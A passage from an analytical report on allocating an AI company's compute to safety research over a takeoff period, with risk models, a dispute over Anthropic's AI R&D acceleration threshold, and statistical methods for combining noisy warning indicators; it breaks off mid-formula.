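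With capability research fixed at 50 percent, the safety share falls when the ratio falls. By month 12, K has quadrupled, 10^F has doubled and A has fallen by about 12 percent, so the ratio is about a tenth of its starting value. If safety starts at 35 percent and customers at 15 percent, this leaves roughly 10 percent for safety and 40 percent for customers.

Rising safety productivity can reverse the decline. The ratio rises when

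monthly growth of σ > λ/A + G/2 − r + 1.15 × dF/dt

where G is the growth rate of compute, about 11.6 percent a month. Since λ/A and dF/dt are positive, σ would have to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month for the ratio to rise at all. If σ rises exponentially with capability, it has to increase more than 3.16-fold over the period. Even that is only a minimum, and it already rules out the threefold rise that Gan tests.

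The baseline assumption of a flat σ looks doubtful, because Gan also assumes that better models make capability research ten times as productive. AI agents already do safety research, as Anthropic's April demonstration showed, so better models would presumably speed up safety research too. But even a tenfold rise in σ appears too small on the baseline path. The shortfall is smallest around month 12, when σ would grow by about 11 percent a month but would need to grow by about 14 percent.

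Other changes to how knowledge accumulates also weaken the case for an early peak. If learning depends on the amount of safety compute instead of its share, growth in compute helps safety research as well as customers, and the two effects can cancel. If lessons from weak models lose value as models get stronger, later research has an advantage because it is more relevant to the most dangerous systems. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work. The ratio could rise in only one of them, which combines a threefold rise in productivity with early knowledge that loses half its protective effect by the end.

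### The case for a rising share

Economists who study growth and catastrophic risk usually reach the opposite conclusion, that the share of effort spent on safety should rise. In their models, people give up consumption to buy safety, and they value extra consumption less and survival more as they get richer. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) shows that under standard preferences the value of life may therefore rise faster than consumption, leading a growing economy to put safety ahead of further growth.

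*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) applies this reasoning to risks that threaten all of humanity. In its model, society divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. In an illustrative simulation, the hazard is proportional to total consumption to the power 0.4, divided by total safety goods to the power 0.3. If both totals double, the hazard rises by about 7 percent. A society that keeps a fixed fraction of its people working on safety therefore faces a rising hazard as it grows, even though its safety effort grows too.

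In Aschenbrenner's model, society reduces the danger by continuing to move people into safety work. The simulation sets curvature, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, at 1.5, and assumes that a year of life is now worth four times a person's annual consumption. If consumption quadrupled, a year of life would be worth ten times the new annual consumption, and people would be willing to give up much more for safety. The hazard rises at first, then falls towards zero as the safety share approaches 100 percent. But if consumption adds to the danger too much faster than safety reduces it, catastrophe is certain in the long run whatever society does.

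Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) keep the link between wealth and willingness to pay for safety in a later paper with the same title. There is some evidence that societies behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with major US health, safety and environmental rules, and to growing research spending on alternative energy. But that evidence covers decades of rising wealth, so it is little help in deciding how a company should divide its chips over 18 months.

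Both sets of models can be right given their own assumptions. Gan's baseline gives customer services the same weight at every date, however abundant they become. It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, whereas in Aschenbrenner's model growth can keep creating danger for centuries. Finally, a fixed safety share in Gan's model gains nothing from growth in total compute.

How quickly extra services lose their value could change the answer even within an 18-month period. Gan's square root corresponds to a curvature of 0.5, at which they lose value slowly. The answer changes near a curvature of 1, where each doubling of services adds the same value. If Gan's equations used Aschenbrenner's 1.5, with capability research still at 50 percent, the best safety share would rise for roughly the first 15 months and then fall. Evidence on AI customers doesn't settle the matter, because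 Gan cites estimates that a 1 percent price cut raises short-run demand for language models by just over 1 percent, which implies a curvature near 1.

A different argument for a rising share is based on how capable the AI systems are. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes the investment needed to keep a technology safe as a tax whose size depends on the technology's capability. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) tentatively argues that the tax on AI peaks when systems are mildly to moderately superhuman.

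AI systems about as capable as people would struggle to gather enough power, or enough chips, to cause an existential catastrophe on their own. By the time AI is far beyond human ability, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to make it safe. In between, AI may automate capability research faster than safety research, partly because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. A company that set its safety share by how much safety work each stage needs would raise it through the early stages and lower it once the theory had matured.

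This peak is compatible with Gan's early spending, because the work that protects a company at the peak may have to come earlier. Gan also puts three quarters of the full-speed hazard in the second half of capability development. The best timing depends largely on which safety work a company can do in advance. A company can develop a general method for detecting deception early, since the method may work on later models, but it can test a particular model for deception only once that model exists. A company that needs both might reasonably put general research first and keep a large reserve of compute for testing near the peak. Gan's baseline leaves out the need for later testing, because all safety work adds to one lasting stock.

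### How much depends on the inputs

The probabilities are based on judgments rather than measurements. Gan takes the 75 percent risk at full speed from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, who also put the risk at 40 percent under a regime that requires companies to make a case for safety. Gan treats the 40 percent as the risk after an initial 12-month pause and chooses σ to match it. That interpretation is Gan's own, and it builds into the model the assumption that safety research is productive.

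Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much the benefit of good timing depends on them.

| Assumption | Constant share | Twelve levels | Gain from timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.68% | 51.01% | 6.67 points |
| Full-speed probability of 25% | 16.34% | 13.76% | 2.58 points |
| Pause cuts the probability to 30% | 51.69% | 43.16% | 8.53 points |
| Pause cuts the probability to 50% | 62.90% | 58.12% | 4.78 points |
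| Half of hazard in the second half of capability | 59.06% | 50.99% | 8.07 points |
| 90% of hazard in the second half of capability | 56.73% | 50.86% | 5.87 points |
| Customer budget of 34.5% | 40.91% | 35.97% | 4.94 points |
| Customer budget of 69.1% | 31.20% | 30.03% | 1.17 points |

Early spending helps in every row, but much less when customers give up a lot. Gan doesn't report the best customer-funded single switch for these variants, so the finding that one step delivers 83 percent of the benefit has been shown only for the baseline.

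Allowing cuts to capability research would change the baseline only slightly. If customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end of the period, the twelve-level rule gains almost nothing from such cuts. If they can use none of it, the rule gains 0.91 points, because customers then lose less when research slows.

The assumption that danger ends with the takeoff period has a larger effect on the level of risk. In a version where the hazard continues after the period ends, a constant 14.5 percent safety share still leaves a 99.25 percent probability of catastrophe. Continuing danger slows the fall in the ratio of safety to customer compute, because knowledge is still useful at the end, but with a flat σ the ratio still falls.

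Gan also models a single company that follows its regulator's instructions, and represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on the delay to any capability milestone. The company knows F exactly, so it never switches at the wrong time, and its safety compute produces knowledge from the first day. In practice, a company starting from 5 percent would immediately have to find useful work for five times as much safety compute, then cut that compute by four fifths a year later.

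### Committing to a constant share in advance

A company may have to choose its safety share before it knows how productive its safety research will be. Gan tests this case with the 13 versions of the technology. They differ in σ, in how well knowledge carries over to stronger models, in whether learning depends on the amount of compute, in whether safety work also speeds up capability research, and in whether danger continues after the period.

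For each constant allocation, Gan calculates regret, the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the constant allocation that would be best if the true version were known. The chosen rule has the smallest worst-case regret. With the 11.5 percent budget and customers who can use all freed compute at the end, it sets safety at 14.5 percent and leaves capability research at 50 percent. Its regret is then zero in all ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability. Under the other budgets and assumptions about customers, its regret in those ten versions is at most 0.28 points.

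The regret is so low because the cost to customers doesn't depend on how well safety research works. The same safety shares therefore fit the budget in all ten versions, and at this budget the largest one is best. The risk can still be very high. If σ is a quarter of its baseline value, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 97.92 to 96.75 percent, though no other constant share within the budget lowers it further.

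This is limited support for a constant share, because Gan compares the rule only with other constant shares. In the baseline, a company that commits to one share gives up the 5.54 points it could gain by switching shares once. Gan doesn't test whether a company could commit to that switch, or to a staircase, with equally little regret.

Uncertainty about whether safety research also advances capability causes more regret. In the versions where it does, a unit of safety compute has the same effect on capability as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Customers then get better models sooner, which makes up for part of their loss, so the company could give safety a larger share if it knew about the effect. Because it doesn't know, its worst regret at the 11.5 percent budget is 5.90 points. Knowing in advance whether safety research has this effect would cut that regret to zero, while knowing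 whether safety productivity is weak wouldn't reduce it.

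## Combining several noisy indicators

The company in Gan's model knows its own capability exactly, so it always knows whether it is time to act. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had to judge this from real measurements. Its policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and the most thorough outside estimate put the speedup at about 2x, with a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x.

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

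The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR its own speedup analyses and its forecasts for a future model. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

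METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Even one index supports several answers. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the newest internal models were added to the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, finds that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a moderately steeper slope, also fits the scores quite well.

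| Analysis of the AECI | Pace as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Before the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| dprkay's slope after a one-off jump | 1.63 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

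Anthropic had already come close to the threshold in the summer. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

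Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter either, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

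In a share-sale filing on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and tentatively judged that this model had not met the threshold. The next day Anthropic filed its determination that the company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

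Part of the dispute comes from the definition. Cotra compares the current pace only with the earlier one, but the policy also compares it with the pace expected today without significant help from AI. METR guessed that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI has sped it up by a factor of roughly 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). METR's central guesses therefore roughly satisfy Cotra's comparison but fall short on the other. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts the AI-driven speedup at 1.7.

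Anthropic settled the question by judgment. A company that wants a rule instead has to decide in advance how to combine several indicators into one signal.

### Counting votes

The simplest method treats each indicator as an alarm that is either on or off. The company can act when any one alarm is on, when all of them are on, or when at least k of the n alarms are on. It can instead average the readings into a weighted index.

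Suppose four indicators make independent errors, at rates that are invented but plausible. Each has a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm when danger is not near, and a 30 percent chance of missing danger when it is near.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 5% | 30% |
| Any one of four | 18.5% | 0.8% |
| At least two of four | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| At least three of four | 0.05% | 34.8% |
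| All four | 0.0006% | 76.0% |

The any-one rule avoids a false alarm only if all four indicators do, which has a probability of 0.95⁴, or 81.5 percent. It misses the danger only if all four indicators miss it, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. The all-four rule rarely gives a false alarm, but it detects the danger only if all four indicators do, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24 percent.

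Requiring two of four indicators to signal danger produces fewer false alarms and misses danger less often than relying on a single indicator. Requiring three of four produces hardly any false alarms but misses danger slightly more often than a single indicator. The best number to require depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

These rates apply to a single reading. If a company takes a reading every month and the errors are independent from month to month, the any-one rule has a 91 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a safe year, and the two-of-four rule has a 16 percent chance.

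Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested four measures of AI progress for acceleration since 2023. Three showed strong evidence of it: the group's own capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. A rule that required two or three of the four measures to agree would therefore register an acceleration, but a rule that required all four would not.

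If the four measures had independent errors, three of them would be extremely unlikely to give false alarms together. But the three measures cover many of the same models, and the faster trend in all of them seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can raise all three measures at once, whether or not AI is speeding up research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of an AI-driven speedup than agreement among three independent measures would be.

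A shared fault raises the false-alarm rate most under the strictest rule. Suppose a flaw in a common benchmark sets off all four alarms in 2 percent of safe readings, and separate faults keep each indicator's total false-alarm rate at 5 percent. The all-four rule then gives a false alarm once in 50 safe readings instead of once in 160,000. Under the two-of-four rule, the rate rises from 1.4 to 2.5 percent. Under the any-one rule, it falls from 18.5 to 13.5 percent because more of the false alarms occur together.

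### Averaging, and the limit set by shared errors

Voting discards information. A reading just below its threshold counts the same as one far below it. A weighted index keeps the readings:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the indicators and the weights w add up to one. If the indicators have equal weights, each has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then the variance of the index is

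σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding indicators shrinks the second term but does not change the first. The square root of the bracket is the index's typical error as a fraction of one indicator's error.

| Correlation between errors | 2 indicators | 4 indicators | 10 indicators | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 50% | 32% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 63% | 53% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 79% | 74% | 71% |
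| 0.8 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 89% |

Averaging four independent indicators halves the error of a single indicator. If the indicators have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four reduces the error only to 79 percent of its original size, and adding more can't reduce it below 71 percent. Two indicators correlated at 0.2 do slightly better than four correlated at 0.5, so a company gains more from a different kind of evidence than from another benchmark.

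In the running example, the ramp raises the safety share by 15 percentage points per unit of speedup. If one indicator measures the speedup with a typical error of 0.4, the share is typically off by 6 points. Averaging four such indicators would cut this to 3 points if their errors were independent, but only to 4.7 points if the errors were correlated at 0.5.

Indicators with unequal errors should get unequal weights in the average. Suppose one indicator has a typical error of 0.2 and another 0.4. If the errors are independent, the best weights are 80 percent for the first and 20 percent for the second. If the errors are correlated at 0.5, the best weights are 100 and 0 percent, because including the noisier indicator no longer improves the average.

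The indicators also need a common unit. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) analyses that report and concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, but presents this as a personal opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. The estimate is of labour, while the AECI figure of 1.9 is for the pace of AI progress, so the two can't be averaged directly.

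A speedup in research requires a much larger gain in labour, as the reasoning behind Cotra's tenfold estimate for labour shows. Better algorithms would have to arrive roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, the labour gain has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. The rest of the tenfold increase allows for good ideas getting harder to find as research accelerates. Informal reports by Anthropic staff of a roughly 12-fold gain are therefore compatible with a speedup of about two. Averaging 12 and 1.9 to get a speedup of 7 would be meaningless, because the first figure measures labour and the second measures speedup.

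Even a single indicator can have an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An index that gives equal credit for each tenfold increase would overstate progress in the first case.

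An average can also hide disagreement among indicators. Readings of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 4.4 average 2.0, as do four readings of 2.0. The 4.4 might come from a broken indicator, or it might be an early warning that the other three don't yet show, and a company would want to know which before it moved thousands of chips.

### From evidence to a probability

Bayesian combination asks how much each reading should change the company's estimate of the danger. The likelihood ratio of a reading is the chance of getting it when danger is near, divided by the chance of getting it when danger is not. For independent indicators,

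new odds = old odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Each indicator in the voting example gives an alarm 70 percent of the time when danger is near and 5 percent of the time when it isn't, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.05 = 14. The absence of an alarm has a ratio of 0.3/0.95, or about 0.32. Suppose the company starts with a 20 percent probability that danger is near, which is odds of 0.25, and two of the four alarms come on. The new odds are

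0.25 × 14 × 14 × 0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 4.9

which is a probability of 83 percent. With one alarm the probability would be 10 percent, and with three it would be 99.5 percent.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability, or prior. The same two alarms raise a prior of 5 percent to 51 percent, and a prior of 50 percent to 95 percent. Expectations differed before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz was unsurprised by its result but reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A rule has to fix the prior in advance, or managers can choose one afterwards that produces the answer they want.

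A smooth schedule can use a probability p directly. With the running example's limits of 6 and 30 percent, the simplest version sets the safety share at 6 + 24p percent. When p is 83 percent, the share is about 26 percent. A two-of-four vote can give only 6 or 30 percent, and even a staircase based on the number of alarms has at most five levels, for counts of zero to four.

Converting four alarms into a probability still gives only five values. To get a truly gradual response, the company has to use the readings themselves. Suppose an indicator's readings centre on a speedup of 1.5 when danger is not near and 2.5 when it is, with normally distributed errors of typical size σ = 0.4. The likelihood ratio of a reading x is then

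LR = e^(k(x − 2.0)), where k = (2.5 − 1.5)/σ² = 6.25

With a prior of 50 percent, a reading of 1.9 gives a probability of 35 percent and a safety share of 14 percent. The probability and share are 50 and 18 percent at a reading of 2.0, and 65 and 22 percent at 2.1.

The resulting schedule is the S-curve described earlier, with its midpoint at a speedup of 2.0. Its steepness k depends on the measurement error. Halving that error raises k from 6.25 to 25, which makes the schedule almost a step. A company therefore has good reason to respond abruptly if it can measure danger precisely, and should respond more gradually if it can't. A lower prior moves the curve to the right, and a prior of 20 percent puts the midpoint at about 2.2.

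Shared errors do more harm when likelihood ratios are multiplied than when readings are averaged, because multiplying counts the same evidence several times. Suppose four readings each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 81, which raises a 20 percent prior to 95 percent. If their errors are correlated at 0.5, the four provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent readings, so the combined ratio is 3^1.6, or about 5.8, and the probability is 59 percent. Ignoring the correlation would set the safety share at 29 percent instead of 20.

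Someone also has to estimate the likelihood ratios, largely from models and judgment, because no company has been through enough dangerous periods to count how often its indicators gave an alarm. Readers can easily miss this when the final probability is stated precisely.

### Indicators that stop working

The combinations so far assume that each indicator's error rates stay constant, but AI research keeps changing what the indicators measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

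A benchmark saturates when models approach its maximum score. A LessWrong discussion started by wunan cites a report in which Anthropic described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation. Once a test saturates, an alarm that comes on when models pass it stays on forever, while an alarm that comes on when scores rise unusually fast can never come on again, because scores near the maximum have no room to rise. The table shows both failures for one of the four indicators in the voting example.

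| Rule | Missed alarms with one indicator stuck off | False alarms with one indicator stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 2.7% | 100% |
| At least two of four | 21.6% | 14.3% |
| At least three of four | 65.7% | 0.7% |
| All four | 100% | 0.01% |

An indicator stuck above its threshold keeps the any-one rule permanently triggered, and one stuck below its threshold prevents the all-four rule from ever triggering. The two-of-four rule still works in either case, but much less accurately. The failure is harder to notice in an index that averages the indicators. If the true speedup is 3.0 and three indicators show it but a saturated one stays at 1.4, the average is 2.6 and the ramp gives a safety share of 27 percent instead of 30.

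An indicator drifts when the same reading gradually comes to mean something else. Kwa's estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI systems write longer code for the same job, the line count rises without any extra research. Todd gives another example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total would accelerate as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company sped up.

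Drift makes a Bayesian rule overconfident. If an indicator's false alarm rate rises from 5 to 20 percent unnoticed, the true likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 14 to 3.5. With a prior of 20 percent, the company would calculate a probability of 78 percent when the correct figure is 47 percent. A voting rule with a fixed threshold has the same problem, but at least it doesn't produce a probability.

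Some indicators also arrive late. Zinner points out that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind those models is already over. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Suppose four otherwise perfect indicators have delays of zero, one, three and six months. The any-one rule triggers immediately, a two-of-four rule after one month, a three-of-four rule after three, and a rule requiring all four after six. If the speedup rises steadily, an equal-weight index lags by the average delay of two and a half months.

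Missing readings need their own rule. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as negative. A voting rule that does this is biased toward indicating safety, while counting the missing reading as an alarm creates the opposite bias. Leaving the reading out turns a two-of-four rule into a two-of-three rule, which has the higher miss rate shown in the table. An index with a missing reading can jump just because it averages fewer indicators.

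Leaving a missing reading out of a Bayesian combination amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1, which is correct only if the gap is unrelated to the danger. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap that was related to the effect being measured. The study compared software developers' work with and without AI to estimate how much AI speeds them up. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The study probably lost many of the people AI helped most, so its estimate of the speedup was likely too low.

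A missing reading is evidence of danger if readings go missing more often when danger is near. If a reading went missing 10 percent of the time when danger was not near and 40 percent of the time when it was, its absence would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would raise a 20 percent probability of danger to 50 percent. The same reasoning applies to figures that a company withholds, provided whoever writes the rule can estimate how much more often the company would withhold them when they were bad.

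## False alarms, missed alarms and the best response to doubt

However a company combines its indicators, they give it only a probability that danger is near, so it will sometimes raise the safety share unnecessarily and sometimes fail to raise it in time. The best rule depends on how bad each error is and how much protection each extra point of safety share adds.

### What each error costs

A false alarm takes compute and staff away from useful work that would have done no harm. Customers get less service if the compute comes from their share, and wait longer for better models if it comes from capability research. In Gan's model, taking ten percentage points of compute from capability research for the whole takeoff period delays the end of takeoff by a little over a month. Gan finds that taking safety compute from research does less harm than taking it from customers when research uses more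 than about 64 percent of the total. Anthropic's research share may be that high, because paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, though the remainder also covers free users and internal use.

False alarms also make later alarms less credible. Managers who have twice broken up a research programme over a false alarm will look hard for reasons to ignore the third, and competitors who kept going will be ahead.

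A missed alarm leaves the company developing dangerous systems with too little protection, and the harm depends heavily on when it happens. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates the monthly hazard for the scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It starts at 0.0047 and ends at 1.20, a rate that would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted one month. Three quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three months. A three-month delay in the alarm may therefore do little immediate harm at the start of the period but make the alarm useless at the end.

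Economists who estimate the value of avoiding such a catastrophe get very large numbers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value US agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person, even without counting future generations. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate a similarly low risk.

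These are losses to society as a whole. The company bears most of the loss from a false alarm, but other people bear most of the harm from a missed one, so a company that counts only its own losses will wait too long to act.

### When the choice is all or nothing

Suppose the company can only choose between the low share and the high one. Let p be the probability that danger is near, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed one. Raising the share has an expected error cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it alone has an expected error cost of pM. The company should raise the share when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means when

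p > F/(F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss is five times as harmful, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 percent. If a miss is twenty times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

M is the harm that acting would have prevented, minus the losses it would have caused. It is smaller than the total harm of the catastrophe because extra safety work prevents only part of that harm. If the work prevents half as much harm as the company thought, the 4.8 percent threshold doubles to 9.5 percent. Doubt about whether safety research works is therefore a reason to wait for stronger evidence before acting.

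The formula also gives the number of alarms to require in the earlier example of four independent indicators and a 20 percent prior. The probability of danger is about 0.25 percent with no alarms on, 10 percent with one and 83 percent with two. A company should therefore act on a single alarm if it considers a miss twenty times as bad as a false alarm, and wait for two if it considers the errors equally bad.

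A low threshold leads to many false alarms. When the probability is exactly 4.8 percent, 20 in 21 cases will turn out to be safe. That trade is right if the losses from false and missed alarms are estimated correctly, but a company should tell its staff and investors beforehand to expect many false alarms. If lost credibility doubles F, the loss from a false alarm, the threshold rises from 4.8 to 9.1 percent.

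### When a gradual response is better

A company can usually choose a share between the two extremes. Let s be the extra safety share above the company's normal level, in percentage points, and let each point cost c. If danger is near, it does harm D when s is zero. Suppose each extra point removes the same fraction of whatever harm remains, so that the first point prevents more than the tenth. The total expected cost is then

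cs + pD × e^(−ks)

where k measures how effective safety work is. One more point costs c and prevents kpD × e^(−ks) of expected harm. The company should keep adding points until the two are equal, which gives

s = ln(kpD/c)/k

when kpD is greater than c, and zero otherwise. This is a smooth schedule. It starts at zero when p reaches c/(kD), and each doubling of p after that adds the same number of points, ln(2)/k.

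This invented example uses the same range as before, 6 to 30 percent of research compute, so s can go from 0 to 24, with c = 1, D = 400 and k = 0.1. Each additional seven points or so halves the remaining harm, and adding all 24 removes 91 percent of the original harm. At a 10 percent probability of danger, the best addition is ln(0.1 × 0.1 × 400)/0.1 = ln(4)/0.1, or 13.9 points, which brings the safety share to about 20 percent.

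Now suppose instead that returns are linear, so every point removes the same amount of harm, 3.75 percent of D. All 24 points remove 90 percent, almost the same total as before. The expected cost is

cs + pD × (1 − 0.0375s) = pD + s × (c − 0.0375pD)

The last bracket doesn't contain s, so its sign is the same for every point. The company should add all 24 points if the bracket is negative, because it then saves more than it loses on each one, and none if the bracket is positive. The sign changes when p is 1/15, or about 6.7 percent. On each point the company loses 1, and it saves 0.9 when p is 6 percent and 1.05 when p is 7 percent.

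| Probability of danger | Best safety share, diminishing returns | Best safety share, linear returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 6% |
| 6% | 14.8% | 6% |
| 7% | 16.3% | 30% |
| 10% | 19.9% | 30% |
| 20% | 26.8% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

Much of the dispute over whether to use a smooth schedule or a threshold trigger is about the returns to safety research. If returns diminish, a company that insists on a trigger should raise its safety share when the probability reaches 6.6 percent. At that probability its expected loss is 26.4, compared with 19.7 under the smooth schedule. At a probability of 20 percent, the difference is only about half a unit.

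The smooth schedule also limits the loss from errors in p. Suppose the true probability is 10 percent and the company thinks it is 5 percent. The loss under the smooth schedule is then 26.9 instead of the ideal 23.9. The step rule doesn't trigger, and the loss is 40.

Misjudging the effectiveness of safety work can leave the best share unchanged. If effectiveness (k) is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the best addition at a 10 percent probability is still 13.9 points, because weaker research needs more compute but also yields less benefit from it. The remaining danger, however, doubles. If k is below 0.025, the best addition is zero.

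### Which returns are realistic

Jones uses the same exponential form for society's spending against AI risk, except that giving up more consumption gets steadily more painful. The best level of spending still closely follows the logarithm of the risk. It is 8.3 percent of GDP for an extinction risk of 0.5 percent, 15.8 percent for a risk of 1 percent and 23.2 percent for 2 percent, so each doubling of the risk adds about seven and a half percentage points. There is also a cut-off below which the best spending is zero. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, a third of the draws fell below this cut-off, usually because the risk was tiny or the spending ineffective.

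Diminishing returns also limit how much is worth spending. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on information security never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to the control of AI agents and treats anything above that limit as over-insurance. The exponential formula gives the same limit. Its best spending as a fraction of expected loss is ln(m)/m, where m = kpD/c, and this is never more than 1/e. The limit does not apply under linear returns. Just above the threshold in the example, the company spends 24 to avoid an expected loss of about 27.

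None of this shows that safety research has diminishing returns. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the usual reason to expect them, that researchers solve the easiest problems first, but its own estimate assumes that research reduces risk linearly, by about one percentage point a year. It also points out that many researchers can work on separate problems in parallel, which is a reason to expect returns closer to linear. Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

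The exponential formula suggests that a gradual schedule makes most sense where a large safety effort would remove most of the danger and most of that reduction would come from the early work. For the share to go from the first extra point to the last, the probability of danger has to rise by the same factor by which the full effort cuts the harm. In the example, all 24 points cut the harm 11-fold, so the share climbs slowly as the probability goes from 2.5 to about 28 percent. If k were 0.01, the full effort would cut the harm by only a fifth, and the share would go from bottom to top while the probability rose by about a quarter, which is close to a step.

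Even with linear returns, a smooth schedule is best if each additional point of safety share costs more than the last, as it would if customers lost their least valuable services first. Start-up costs, by contrast, favour a jump. If any increase required a reorganisation costing 5 units, the company in the diminishing-returns example should wait until the probability reaches 5.9 percent instead of 2.5, raise the share by 8.6 points at once, and follow the smooth schedule from there.

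The people involved may also not accept any estimate of p. A company could then minimise its worst regret, which is the most it could lose compared with making the right choice. Suppose returns are linear and the company makes a fraction f of the full increase. Its regret is fF if the danger isn't near and (1 − f)M if it is. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at f = M/(F + M). If the loss from a miss is twenty times the loss from a false alarm, the company should make about 95 percent of the increase, and if the losses are equal it should make half. So deep doubt about p can justify a partial response even when the best response to any definite value of p would be all or nothing.

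### Adding up evidence over time

A company gets new readings every month, and a series of slightly high readings can mean more than one very high one. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds them up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the standard version:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − δ/2)

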